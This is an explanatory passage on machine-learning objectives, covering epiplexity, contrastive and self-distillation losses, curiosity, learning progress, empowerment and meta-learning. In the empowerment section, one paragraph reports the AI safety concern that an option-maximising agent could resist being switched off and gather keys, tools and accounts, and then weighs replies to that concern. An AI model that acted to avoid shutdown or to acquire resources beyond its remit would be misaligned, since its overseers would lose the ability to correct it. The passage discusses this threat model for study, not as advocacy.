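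Experiments with cellular automata show the difference between structure and noise. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its random starting state:

- Under rule 15, the row forms regular patterns. The loss fell quickly to its lowest level, and both entropy and epiplexity were low.
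- Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Entropy was at its maximum and there was almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short, so the size of the generating program does not explain the difference.

One can estimate epiplexity by adding up how far the loss on each training example is above its final value. If the loss on five successive examples is 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits. For noise, the loss never falls and the estimate is zero. This shortcut is not rigorous. Finzi and colleagues also give a stricter method, which typically takes two to ten times as long. The shortcut's estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

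*Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that gradient steps could use directly. Epiplexity is therefore more useful so far for choosing data than as a training loss.

A learner with limited computation can also need to learn more structure than an unlimited one. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model without enough computation to apply the rule step by step has to learn how these patterns behave. When Finzi and colleagues allowed enough computation for a model that worked through the intermediate steps, epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. Sutskever's ideal compressor would use the short rule from the start, so it is a poor guide to what real models learn from such data. For natural data, however, Finzi and colleagues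 expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic scale.

They also compared text, chess games and small images under the same limit on computation. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, although images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. This would help explain why training on text has improved performance on a wider range of tasks than training on images has.

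The chess results show more directly that a model with a higher loss can learn something more useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games in two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final board position, which the model could work out from the moves. The other gave the position first, so the model had to predict the moves that had led to it. The second format gave a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the model from the second format was considerably better at judging which side had the advantage. Choosing the format by loss alone would have produced the worse model for that task. Still, a clear improvement on only one of two tasks is limited evidence, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a model learns is relevant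 to any particular task.

### Agreement between two views

If most of the information in a picture is unneeded detail, a learner can avoid predicting pixels. Joint-embedding methods make two views of the same picture, for example by cropping it in different places or changing its colours. A neural network turns each view into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training makes the two representations more similar. The representations can leave out anything that differs between the views, such as the exact colours.

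Contrastive methods also push apart the representations of different pictures. Let z be the representation of one view, z⁺ that of the other view of the same picture, and z₁ to zₙ a set of candidates made up of z⁺ and views of other pictures. The usual loss is

L = −log₂ [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here s measures how similar two representations are, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct match, so this is the cross-entropy loss again, applied to picking the matching view.

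Suppose there are three candidates. The correct one has a similarity of 0.9 to z, the other two have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2, and τ is 0.5. The correct candidate gets a probability of 0.76 and the loss is 0.39 bits. If the network gave every picture the same representation, all three similarities would be equal, the probability would be 1/3 and the loss would rise to 1.58 bits. Comparing against other pictures therefore penalises a constant output. However, two photographs of different cups also count as a mismatch, so the network can learn to separate them even when a later task needs them to be recognised as the same kind of object.

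Without the other pictures, the simplest loss is the squared distance between the two representations, or between one representation and a prediction of it made from the other. A network can reduce this distance to zero by giving every picture the same representation, such as (3, 3), a failure called collapse. Collapse doesn't arise in the same way when a model predicts pixels, because the picture determines the correct answer and a constant prediction would usually be wrong. In representation space, the network produces both the prediction and its target, so it can make the target trivial to predict. The target also doesn't meet the test for external feedback, because it changes when the network's parameters change.

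One way to prevent collapse is to add terms to the loss. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (Kittler, Atito and Awais, 2026) lists VICReg among the methods that do this. VICReg adds a penalty if any number in the representation varies too little from picture to picture, which rules out giving every picture the representation (3, 3). A second penalty applies when two numbers rise and fall together. If one picture had the representation (1, 1) and another (5, 5), the second number would only repeat the first. Barlow Twins, a related method, also reduces this repetition.

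SimSiam instead treats the representation of one view as a fixed target during each gradient step, so the step adjusts the parameters only through the other view. A constant representation would still have the lowest possible loss, but in practice training does not usually produce one.

In a third family, which includes the DINO models, a teacher network gives each picture a probability of belonging to each of a set of clusters. A student network receives an altered view of the picture and learns to match those probabilities by reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' outputs. The teacher then either copies the student's parameters or keeps a slow average of them. Kittler and colleagues show that, with no further constraint, the divergence is lowest when the teacher's output matches the student's, so both networks could put every picture in the same cluster.

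Kittler and colleagues therefore add a term that favours using all the clusters equally. From this they derive a correction that divides the teacher's probability for each cluster by the average share of pictures in that cluster, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose cluster A holds 90% of the pictures on average and cluster B holds 10%. For a picture with probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the division gives 0.89 and 2, which become 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling, so the student learns to move this picture towards B. A picture with 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B still belongs mainly to A, with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32.

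This correction does not prevent every form of collapse. If every picture had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction would turn them all into 0.5 and 0.5, which still carry no information about the individual picture. DINO models counter this by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, so that some clusters get clearly higher probabilities than others.

Kittler and colleagues also show that their correction simplifies to centring, which subtracts each cluster's average score over a batch of pictures. Centring takes less computation, and developers had already adopted it because it worked. The 2026 result explains existing methods theoretically and does not offer a new method with better scores. The practical progress has come from scale. DINOv2 was trained on hundreds of millions of selected images, and its 2025 successor, DINOv3, extended the approach to models with billions of parameters.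 The similarities between parts of an image had deteriorated during long training, so DINOv3 added Gram anchoring, which keeps them close to those in an earlier version of the model.

### How people measure usefulness

None of these losses measures what people want from a model. A loss of 2 bits per word does not show whether a language model can solve an equation, and close agreement between two crops of a photograph does not show whether a vision model can find a tumour. Developers test for these abilities afterwards, usually with labelled data. They train simple classifiers on the features of vision models, as with DINO and iGPT, and they test language models on sets of questions or train them further on a particular task.

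Models with lower loss tend to score better on common tests. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a strong linear relation between how well models compress and how well they score on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics. This supports the main idea behind Sutskever's argument. But the relation comes from comparing different models on tests that researchers selected, and larger models trained on more data tend to both compress better and score higher. It does not imply that lowering the loss on any data set will make a model more useful.

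The choice of test can also change which model looks best. In Lao's comparison of DINO models, testing on ImageNet may have favoured those trained on object-centred pictures. Testing the chess models only on puzzles would have shown almost no difference between the two formats.

Finzi and colleagues argue that no set of tests can cover everything people will ask of a general-purpose language model. Test questions can also leak into the training data, and developers who choose training data by test scores may improve the scores more than the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Finzi and colleagues offer epiplexity as a way to compare data without first choosing a task. To support this, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method for selecting training text had improved a language model's results, and found that the selected text also had higher estimated epiplexity. However,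 their evidence that epiplexity measures something useful still came from tasks and texts that people had chosen, namely seven language tasks, two other collections of text and the two chess tasks.

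## Objectives for agents that act without a reward from outside

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, unlike those of a program that learns from a fixed collection of text. A robot that never leaves one corner of a room collects thousands of pictures of that corner, but however well it compresses them, it learns nothing about the rest of the building. An agent therefore needs a way to choose between actions, and if nobody supplies a reward, it has to compute one. Researchers call a reward computed from the learner's own state an intrinsic reward, and the agent learns to maximize it through ordinary reinforcement learning.

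### Prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward pays the agent for whatever it predicts badly. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action, and its reward is the surprise of what follows:

r = −log₂ p(next observation | current observation, action)

Training the policy leads the agent to places where surprise is still high, and training the model then lowers the surprise there. Once the model predicts a room well, the agent no longer gets a reward for exploring it and moves on.

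Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes and a walking robot with eight joints. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure performance. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals part of the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if its only reward is one point for each moment it stays alive.

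Predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. The agents did better when they predicted a shorter description of the screen. One kind of description came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so it mostly kept what the agent could affect. Curious agents using this description scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for those using a description from a random, untrained network.

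In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator crashed. Curious agents also tended to avoid dying, since death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

A randomly acting agent is easy to beat, but the curious agents did worse than one in a few games, such as Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that following curiosity tends to raise the score in so many games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the agents benefited from human guidance, much as vision models benefit from photographers who centre their subjects.

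Curiosity can also help when a task has its own reward. In a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end, an agent trained only on that reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. If the television has 16 equally likely channels, each switch produces 4 bits of surprise, even if the agent's model of the television is perfect. A familiar corridor produces almost none, so an agent rewarded for surprise gets more reward by standing in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

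Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for a predictor that makes ideal use of its evidence, the expected surprise is the sum of two quantities:

E[−log₂ p(s | h)] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

Here s is the next observation, h the history so far and θ the unknown rules of the environment. The first term is the information gain, or how much the observation is expected to reveal about the rules. The second is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the rules.

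For example, suppose a switch either always lights a red lamp or always lights a green one, and the agent has no idea which. The first press gives 1 bit of surprise, all of it information gain, and later presses give none. Pressing a button that tosses a fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise every time, all of it noise. The prediction-error reward is the same for the first press of the switch and the first press of the button.

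### Learning progress

Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, recounts that his own first curious agents, in 1990, used prediction error. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement in the predictions instead:

r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C measures how badly a model accounts for the history, for instance by the number of bits the model needs to encode the history. The new model is the old one after learning from the latest observation. Both models must be tested on the same data, because otherwise an easy stretch of the history could make it seem that the model had improved.

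An example with three boxes shows how the two rewards differ. Each time the agent opens a box, it sees one of 16 pictures. The noise box shows a random picture, and the agent's model already gives each of the 16 a probability of 1/16. The mastered box always shows a picture the model predicts with certainty. The learnable box always shows the same, initially unfamiliar picture, and the probability the model gives it rises from 1/16 to 1/8, then 1/2, then 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we measure progress as the fall in surprise on the newest picture only.

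| Opening | Noise: surprise | Noise: progress | Mastered: surprise | Mastered: progress | Learnable: surprise | Learnable: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 bits | 4 bits |

An agent rewarded for surprise gets the most reward from the noise box, which gives 4 bits at every opening. An agent rewarded for progress gets reward only from the learnable box, and from the fourth opening on, the agent has a reason to look elsewhere. It can also learn where to look. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which every red box holds a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box holds noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

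Progress depends on the learner as well as on the data. The digits of π, like pseudorandom strings, look like noise to a simple statistical learner, so it gets no reward for trying to predict them. Early attempts at a learnable subject also bring no reward if progress is slow to start.

Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation, because testing two models on an agent's whole history takes longer as the history grows. Practical systems therefore take shortcuts. In one of Schmidhuber's early versions, a second network learned to predict how much the predictor would change, and the agent went where the second network predicted large changes. Noise makes the predictor's targets vary wildly but changes the predictor little over time, and the second network could learn to predict these small changes.

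Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a method that requires less computation, using sequence models, the family that includes language models. Such a model can adapt its predictions to the observations in its context, the input it is currently processing, without changing its parameters, so it would not need retraining after every step. But measuring learning progress requires the model to predict an observation it has already learned from, and a sequence model's ordinary predictions generally do not provide this.

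Their substitute for information gain measures how much better the model predicts later observations when it is given a particular observation than when that observation is masked. But this also rewards the agent for observations that teach it nothing about the rules. For example, seeing where a ball is helps an agent predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows every law of motion. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. However, if each result depends only on the action and the unknown rules, as when a chemist tests a fresh sample each time, the substitute approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer.

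### Minimising surprise, and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the opposite idea, that living things act so as to keep their surprise low over the long run. An organism usually cannot calculate its surprise exactly, so the theory uses a quantity that is never smaller:

F = −log₂ p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

Here o is what the organism observes, s is the hidden state of the world and q is the organism's belief about that state. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this belief and the best possible belief given the observation. Perception lowers F by improving the belief, and action lowers it by changing what the organism observes.

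Critics object that such an organism should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it, yet animals generally don't do this. Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model, which includes expectations about its own body and way of life. Suppose a fox's model gives a probability of 0.99 to having eaten in the last two days. Having eaten then carries about 0.01 bits of surprise, and not having eaten carries 6.64 bits. Staying in the dark room therefore becomes very surprising once the fox has gone two days without food, though the room might suit an animal that lives in caves. Versions of the theory that cover planning also give the agent credit for expected information gain, so it may explore before it settles anywhere.

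The reply answers the objection, but only by making the expectation of being fed serve the same purpose as a reward for eating. That expectation must also persist despite contrary evidence, because a fox that learned from experience to expect hunger would find starving in the dark unsurprising. Something therefore has to fix certain expectations in advance, which evolution could do for an animal and a designer would have to do for a program. The system still needs a goal, but the principle supplies it as a fixed expectation instead of a reward.

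### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards an agent for being in situations where its actions make a difference. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the largest amount of information that the agent's action can carry about the next state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here s is the current state, A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The first entropy is high when many different next states are possible, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result.

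On a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, each action has only one possible result, so the second entropy is zero. On open floor, the five actions lead to five different cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so it can reach only three cells and the empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Reaching this figure requires the agent to choose evenly among the three cells. If it picked among the five actions at random, it would stay put three times in five, and the information would be only 1.37 bits.

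Noise does not attract this agent. If a slippery patch of floor sends it to one of five cells at random, regardless of its action, both entropies are 2.32 bits and the empowerment is zero.

Looking further ahead takes more computation. With two moves, an agent on open floor can reach 13 cells, or 3.70 bits, but the program must consider 25 action sequences. With ten moves, there are almost ten million. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm separately for each state. This standard method adjusts the probabilities of the action sequences step by step until the information reaches its maximum.

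In most environments, the agent must also first learn a model of its actions' effects. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) warns that errors in this model could lead an agent to prefer states where its actions increase uncertainty.

Empowerment gives an agent little reason to explore. On a large open floor, every cell away from the walls has the same value, so an agent that looks one move ahead can stay in the middle forever. The measure also counts every distinguishable outcome equally, so a choice between five rooms has the same value as a choice between five positions of a finger.

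Empowerment is also not always an intrinsic reward. The empowerment of a corner depends on the walls and the available moves, not on anything the agent has learned. If a program computes it from the true map, the agent receives 1.58 bits whatever the agent's parameters are, so by the earlier test the reward is external feedback. The reward is intrinsic only when the agent estimates it from its own model.

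Some AI safety researchers worry about agents driven to keep their options open. A switched-off robot has only one possible next state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent with this drive that could foresee being switched off would have a reason to prevent it, and to acquire more keys, tools and accounts. The worry extends to agents with other goals, because options are useful for most goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) formalizes this point. If rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, an agent's average empowerment sets a lower limit on the reward it can expect.

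One reply is that the danger depends on what the agent can foresee. An agent that looks one move ahead on a grid with no off switch has no shutdown to avoid. That is true, but it offers little reassurance about agents that plan far ahead using realistic models of the world. Others propose rewarding a machine for the empowerment of the person it assists. The machine would then gain by giving that person more options, including the option to switch it off. This is a more promising answer, but having more options does not necessarily make a person better off. Such a machine might resist when someone wants to make a binding commitment, and its designers would still have to decide whose options count when two people disagree.

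### Behaviours that a classifier can tell apart

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole stretches of behaviour. The best-known method is DIAYN (2018), short for "Diversity Is All You Need". At the start of each attempt, the program draws a number z, which stands for a skill, and the policy acts with that number as an extra input. A classifier then tries to work out z from the states the agent visits. The reward is

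r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely skills, p is 1/8. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is 2.85 bits. If it can only guess, the reward is zero. The policy therefore learns to behave differently for each number, and a simulated robot might run forwards for one and roll over for another.

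The reward in this example can't exceed 3 bits, and the agent can earn all 3 without learning to move, because the classifier can tell apart eight slightly different ways of standing still as well as eight ways of moving. This resembles collapse, since the agent meets the objective without learning what we would normally call skills. Some later methods replace the classifier with a model that predicts what will happen under each skill. That favours skills with predictable consequences, which are more useful for planning.

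### Comparing the drives by what the agent learns

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in otherwise similar agents and sorted them into three families. Curiosity rewards are based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards are given for visiting rarely seen states. Competency rewards include empowerment and skill discovery.

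Each agent explored to gain intrinsic reward and used the experience to train a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. A separate controller then learned a task by practising inside the world model. Task rewards trained only this controller and a predictor of those rewards, so they could not influence the exploration or the world model.

In 25 simulated body-control tasks, where the agents sensed the positions of their joints, many of the intrinsic rewards produced controllers that performed as well as an agent trained on the task itself. Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, was much harder. Agents that explored it using images reached at most 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that the quantities behind empowerment and skill discovery are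 too hard to estimate from images.

Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, although no single reward was best everywhere. Plain prediction error did better on average than two versions that learned special features. The best reward in Craftax, Never Give Up, multiplies a state's novelty within the current attempt by its novelty over the agent's whole life. An agent first trained with this reward scored 15.8 after 500,000 further steps with the game's own reward, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

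However, the first agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it had more experience in total. This preparation saves effort only if exploring without a task is easy or if the same world model can be used for several tasks. All the experiments were in simulation, and Keller and colleagues leave transfer to real robots to future work.

Some companies are trying to use the same idea to produce training data. Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL* describes an agent that searches for situations in which a world model fails, and a trainer that uses those failures to improve the model. In Odyssey's own comparisons, the improved model renders flowing waterfalls that the earlier one froze or distorted. An agent that looks for failures still faces the noisy-TV problem when failures come from randomness that no model could predict.

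### Curiosity in language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions such as running a command or searching the web. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents of this kind explore randomly rather than out of curiosity. The model's parameters stay fixed while the agent works, so raising the randomness of its output or trying many answers changes what it samples but not what it has learned about its surroundings. The argument draws on earlier work by Schmidhuber, a co-author of the paper.

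They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions for the improvement it expects, and keeps what it has learned after its context is gone. For example, an agent testing a new material would hold several hypotheses, run the experiment for which their predictions differ most, and use the updated hypotheses to choose the next one. An agent that tries ideas in arbitrary order and records the failures would not count as curious. Open-ended curiosity, they add, requires the agent to decide for itself what is worth predicting.

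Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model's predictions improve as its context fills up. They argue that this does not count as curiosity, because the model does not choose actions for the sake of the improvement and loses it when the context ends. Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "curiosity", but they also propose tests that could settle the factual part. One test gives an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the more informative one. That preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic reward.

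Some evidence suggests that today's agents are not very curious. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks, including programming problems. The agents struggled to use these unexpected finds. That fits a lack of curiosity, but training that discourages cheating could also lead an agent not to use a ready-made answer.

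Several training methods for language models are described in terms of curiosity but have a different target. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigns low probability, roughly the opposite of rewarding it for confidence. Because a model could earn this bonus by writing improbable nonsense, the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary task reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a novelty bonus from the model's internal representations. This made answers more varied and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

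Both bonuses can be useful, but Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling *CDE*'s bonus curiosity because it measures the model's own output. A model can assign a low probability to its own sentence without having learned anything about the world. *CDE* also keeps the task reward, so its model doesn't learn from the bonus alone.

AutoDiscovery, a system for finding patterns in scientific data, comes closer to their definition. A language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after the system tests it on real data, and the size of the change is the reward that guides the search for further hypotheses. The system chooses which hypotheses to test, but people supply the data sets. An unjustified change in the estimate also earns the same reward as a justified one of the same size.

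Amayuelas and colleagues also describe a system that writes its hypotheses about an environment in ordinary sentences and revises them after each round of observations. It receives no task reward and looks for whatever its hypotheses predict badly. Its designers also tried rewarding learning progress, but rewarding prediction error worked better because progress was hard to estimate. Learning progress is the better reward in theory, but a rough estimate of it can work less well than an accurate measure of error, at least in an environment with little noise.

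## Learning to learn, and how it differs from unsupervised learning

A curious agent computes its own reward, but a person wrote the rule that uses this reward to update the policy, and that rule doesn't change as the agent learns. Learning to learn, also called meta-learning, optimises the learning procedure itself.

Suppose the taxi program has to work in many cities with different fares. In each city it starts at w = 1 and learns from one 2-kilometre ride. With a learning rate of 0.05, one gradient step takes w to 1.8 in a city that charges 3 euros per kilometre, and to 2.2 in a city that charges 4. A second program could try other learning rates, check the resulting error on a later ride in each city, and keep the best rate. It would keep 0.125, because one step at that rate takes w to the correct fare per kilometre in every city.

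The second program has learned how to find a fare from a single 2-kilometre ride, but it hasn't learned any city's fare. Its method is specific to rides of that length, since after a 1-kilometre ride the same learning rate would move w only a quarter of the way to the correct value.

### Two nested loops

The learning within one city is the inner loop, and the search over learning rates is the outer loop. Let φ stand for what the inner loop changes (here w) and θ for what the outer loop changes (here the learning rate). For each task i, the two objectives are

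inner loop: reduce Lᵢ(φ) on the task's training data, using procedure θ, to get φᵢ(θ)

outer loop: choose θ to minimise Σᵢ Mᵢ(φᵢ(θ)) on new data from the same tasks

L is the inner loss and M is the outer objective. They can measure different things, and some inner loops have no explicit loss, only a rule for changing φ. The outer loop uses new data because otherwise it could select procedures that only memorise the training data. A whole task, such as a city, corresponds to a single example in ordinary training.

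*Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) lists a 1987 thesis by Schmidhuber among the earliest work on learning to learn. Around 1990 Yoshua Bengio and others proposed learning the rule that changes the strength of a single connection between two artificial neurons. In 2001 another group trained one neural network to carry out the inner loop. Research grew quickly after 2015, when several groups replaced hand-written training rules with learned ones or trained networks to recognise new kinds of object from a few examples.

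### Learning a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method known as MAML. Its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, and its outer loop learns only the parameters from which the inner loop starts. With one inner step of size α, the outer objective is

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on task i. Ordinary training on the same tasks would minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ), the total loss before the step.

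The two answers can be far apart, as an example with two tasks and one parameter x shows. Task A has the loss (x − 1)², task B has the loss 4(x + 1)², and the inner step has size 0.1. Ordinary training minimizes the sum of the losses, whose slope, 2(x − 1) + 8(x + 1), is zero at x = −0.6. This value is close to task B's solution at −1 because task B's loss rises four times as fast as task A's.

One gradient step on task A leaves 80% of the distance to its solution, while one step on task B leaves 20%. The losses after the step are therefore 0.64(x − 1)² and 0.16(x + 1)², and their sum is lowest at x = 0.6.

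| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Task A after the step | Task B after the step | Total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.6 (ordinary training) | 3.20 | 1.638 | 0.026 | 1.664 |
| x = +0.6 (MAML) | 10.40 | 0.102 | 0.410 | 0.512 |

Ordinary training stays near task B's solution because task B's loss is steep, so errors on that task increase the loss sharply. But a steep loss also has a large gradient, so a single step covers most of the distance to the solution from almost anywhere. A step achieves little on task A, so the best start for learning is close to task A's solution. A step size of 0.125 would solve task B exactly in one step, and the best start would be x = 1, with no loss left on either task.

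Someone who tested the two starting points before any adaptation would reject MAML's, since its loss there is more than three times as high.

Finding this starting point requires a gradient of a gradient, because the outer loop has to account for how the inner step changes with the starting point. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that leaves out this calculation and so takes less compute. In the example, the approximation would give x = 0, where the total loss after the step is 0.8, better than ordinary training but worse than full MAML.

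*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) shows that the same reasoning holds for linear models with many parameters. Ordinary training and MAML both choose a weighted average of the tasks' solutions. Ordinary training weights each task by the curvature of its loss, which is 2 for task A and 8 for task B. When each task has plenty of data, MAML multiplies that weight by the square of the share of the distance to the task's solution that remains after a step. The weights become 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 for task A and 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 for task B, so task A has four times the weight of task B instead of a quarter of it.

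Collins and colleagues prove that MAML gains much over ordinary training only under two conditions. Some tasks must be harder, meaning that gradient descent solves them more slowly, and the solutions of the hard tasks must lie close together and far from those of the easy ones. If hard tasks like A had solutions scattered from −50 to 50, no starting point would be near them all. They also cite several image recognition studies in which training without the inner loop worked about as well, so the extra computation is not always worthwhile.

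### Learned update rules

An outer loop can also change how the inner loop updates its parameters. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for loss functions by combining simple mathematical operations and testing how well agents learned with each one. The search started from scratch on simple control problems and grid worlds, and it rediscovered temporal-difference learning. This standard rule moves the estimated value of a situation towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation.

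They then started the search from DQN, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found two variants that also worked well on other tasks, including Atari games. Both resembled recent algorithms that people had designed to stop agents from overestimating values. Researchers could see the resemblance because the search produces readable formulas.

Other researchers used a neural network as the learning rule. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes one such rule. The outer loop improved it while many agents learned with it, each over its own lifetime, and the rule came to include its own alternative to the value function. The outer loop used only toy environments, but agents trained with the rule also made real progress on Atari games.

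Some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind scaled this approach up in a *Nature* article, whose results Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) summarise on the project's page. Agents normally predict quantities that their designers have defined, such as the value of an action. The agents in this project also make predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, uses an agent's predictions and rewards to compute the loss that trains the agent's policy and predictions.

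The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first the agents update themselves at random. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The program estimates how well they perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that the agents it trains perform better. Once the outer loop finishes, the rule can train new agents in environments it was not developed on.

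Oh and colleagues developed a first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of game-like environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those two collections to the outer loop's environments to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the learned rules beat or were competitive with the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. Performance improved as they added more environments and made them more varied. Some of the predictions without an assigned meaning came to signal upcoming large rewards and upcoming changes in how random the agent's policy was.

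This is the strongest result so far for learned reinforcement-learning rules, though "competitive" could mean that a hand-written algorithm still did better on some benchmarks. All the tests were in simulated environments with built-in scores. The agents learn from those scores, and the outer loop uses them to evaluate the meta-network, so both loops receive external feedback.

The best way to run the outer loop is less clear. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of earlier comparisons between methods.

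### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task without any change to its parameters. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will often supply the translation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this ability in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by giving it tasks and examples purely as text, with no gradient steps. On some tasks GPT-3 came close to the best earlier systems, which were fine-tuned for each task, but it struggled on other data sets.

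In a language model, the outer loop is the original training on next-word prediction. The inner loop runs while the model processes the prompt, and it changes only the network's temporary internal values. Nobody designed this inner loop, but training favours it because it lowers the next-word loss. In a document that lists ten translations, for example, a model that uses the early ones to predict the later ones has a lower total loss than one that ignores them. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) accordingly treats language modelling as a way to learn to learn from unlabelled text.

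Researchers disagree about whether the network runs a recognisable learning algorithm when it does this. The case in favour starts with some arithmetic. Language models are usually transformers, networks in which attention layers combine information from earlier parts of the text, giving more weight to the parts that match the current one. Suppose a prompt gives taxi fares of 3 euros for 1 kilometre and 6 euros for 2 kilometres, and asks for the fare for 3 kilometres. A program that starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.2 on half the summed squared error gets

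w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

and estimates 9 euros. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. It weights each known fare by the product of its distance and the new distance, and adds up the results:

0.2 × (3 × (1 × 3) + 6 × (2 × 3)) = 9

One layer of attention can therefore implement one gradient step, and several layers can implement several steps. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives such a construction and strong evidence that small, attention-only transformers learn it when trained on simple regression tasks like this one. Deeper networks learned an accelerated version of gradient descent.

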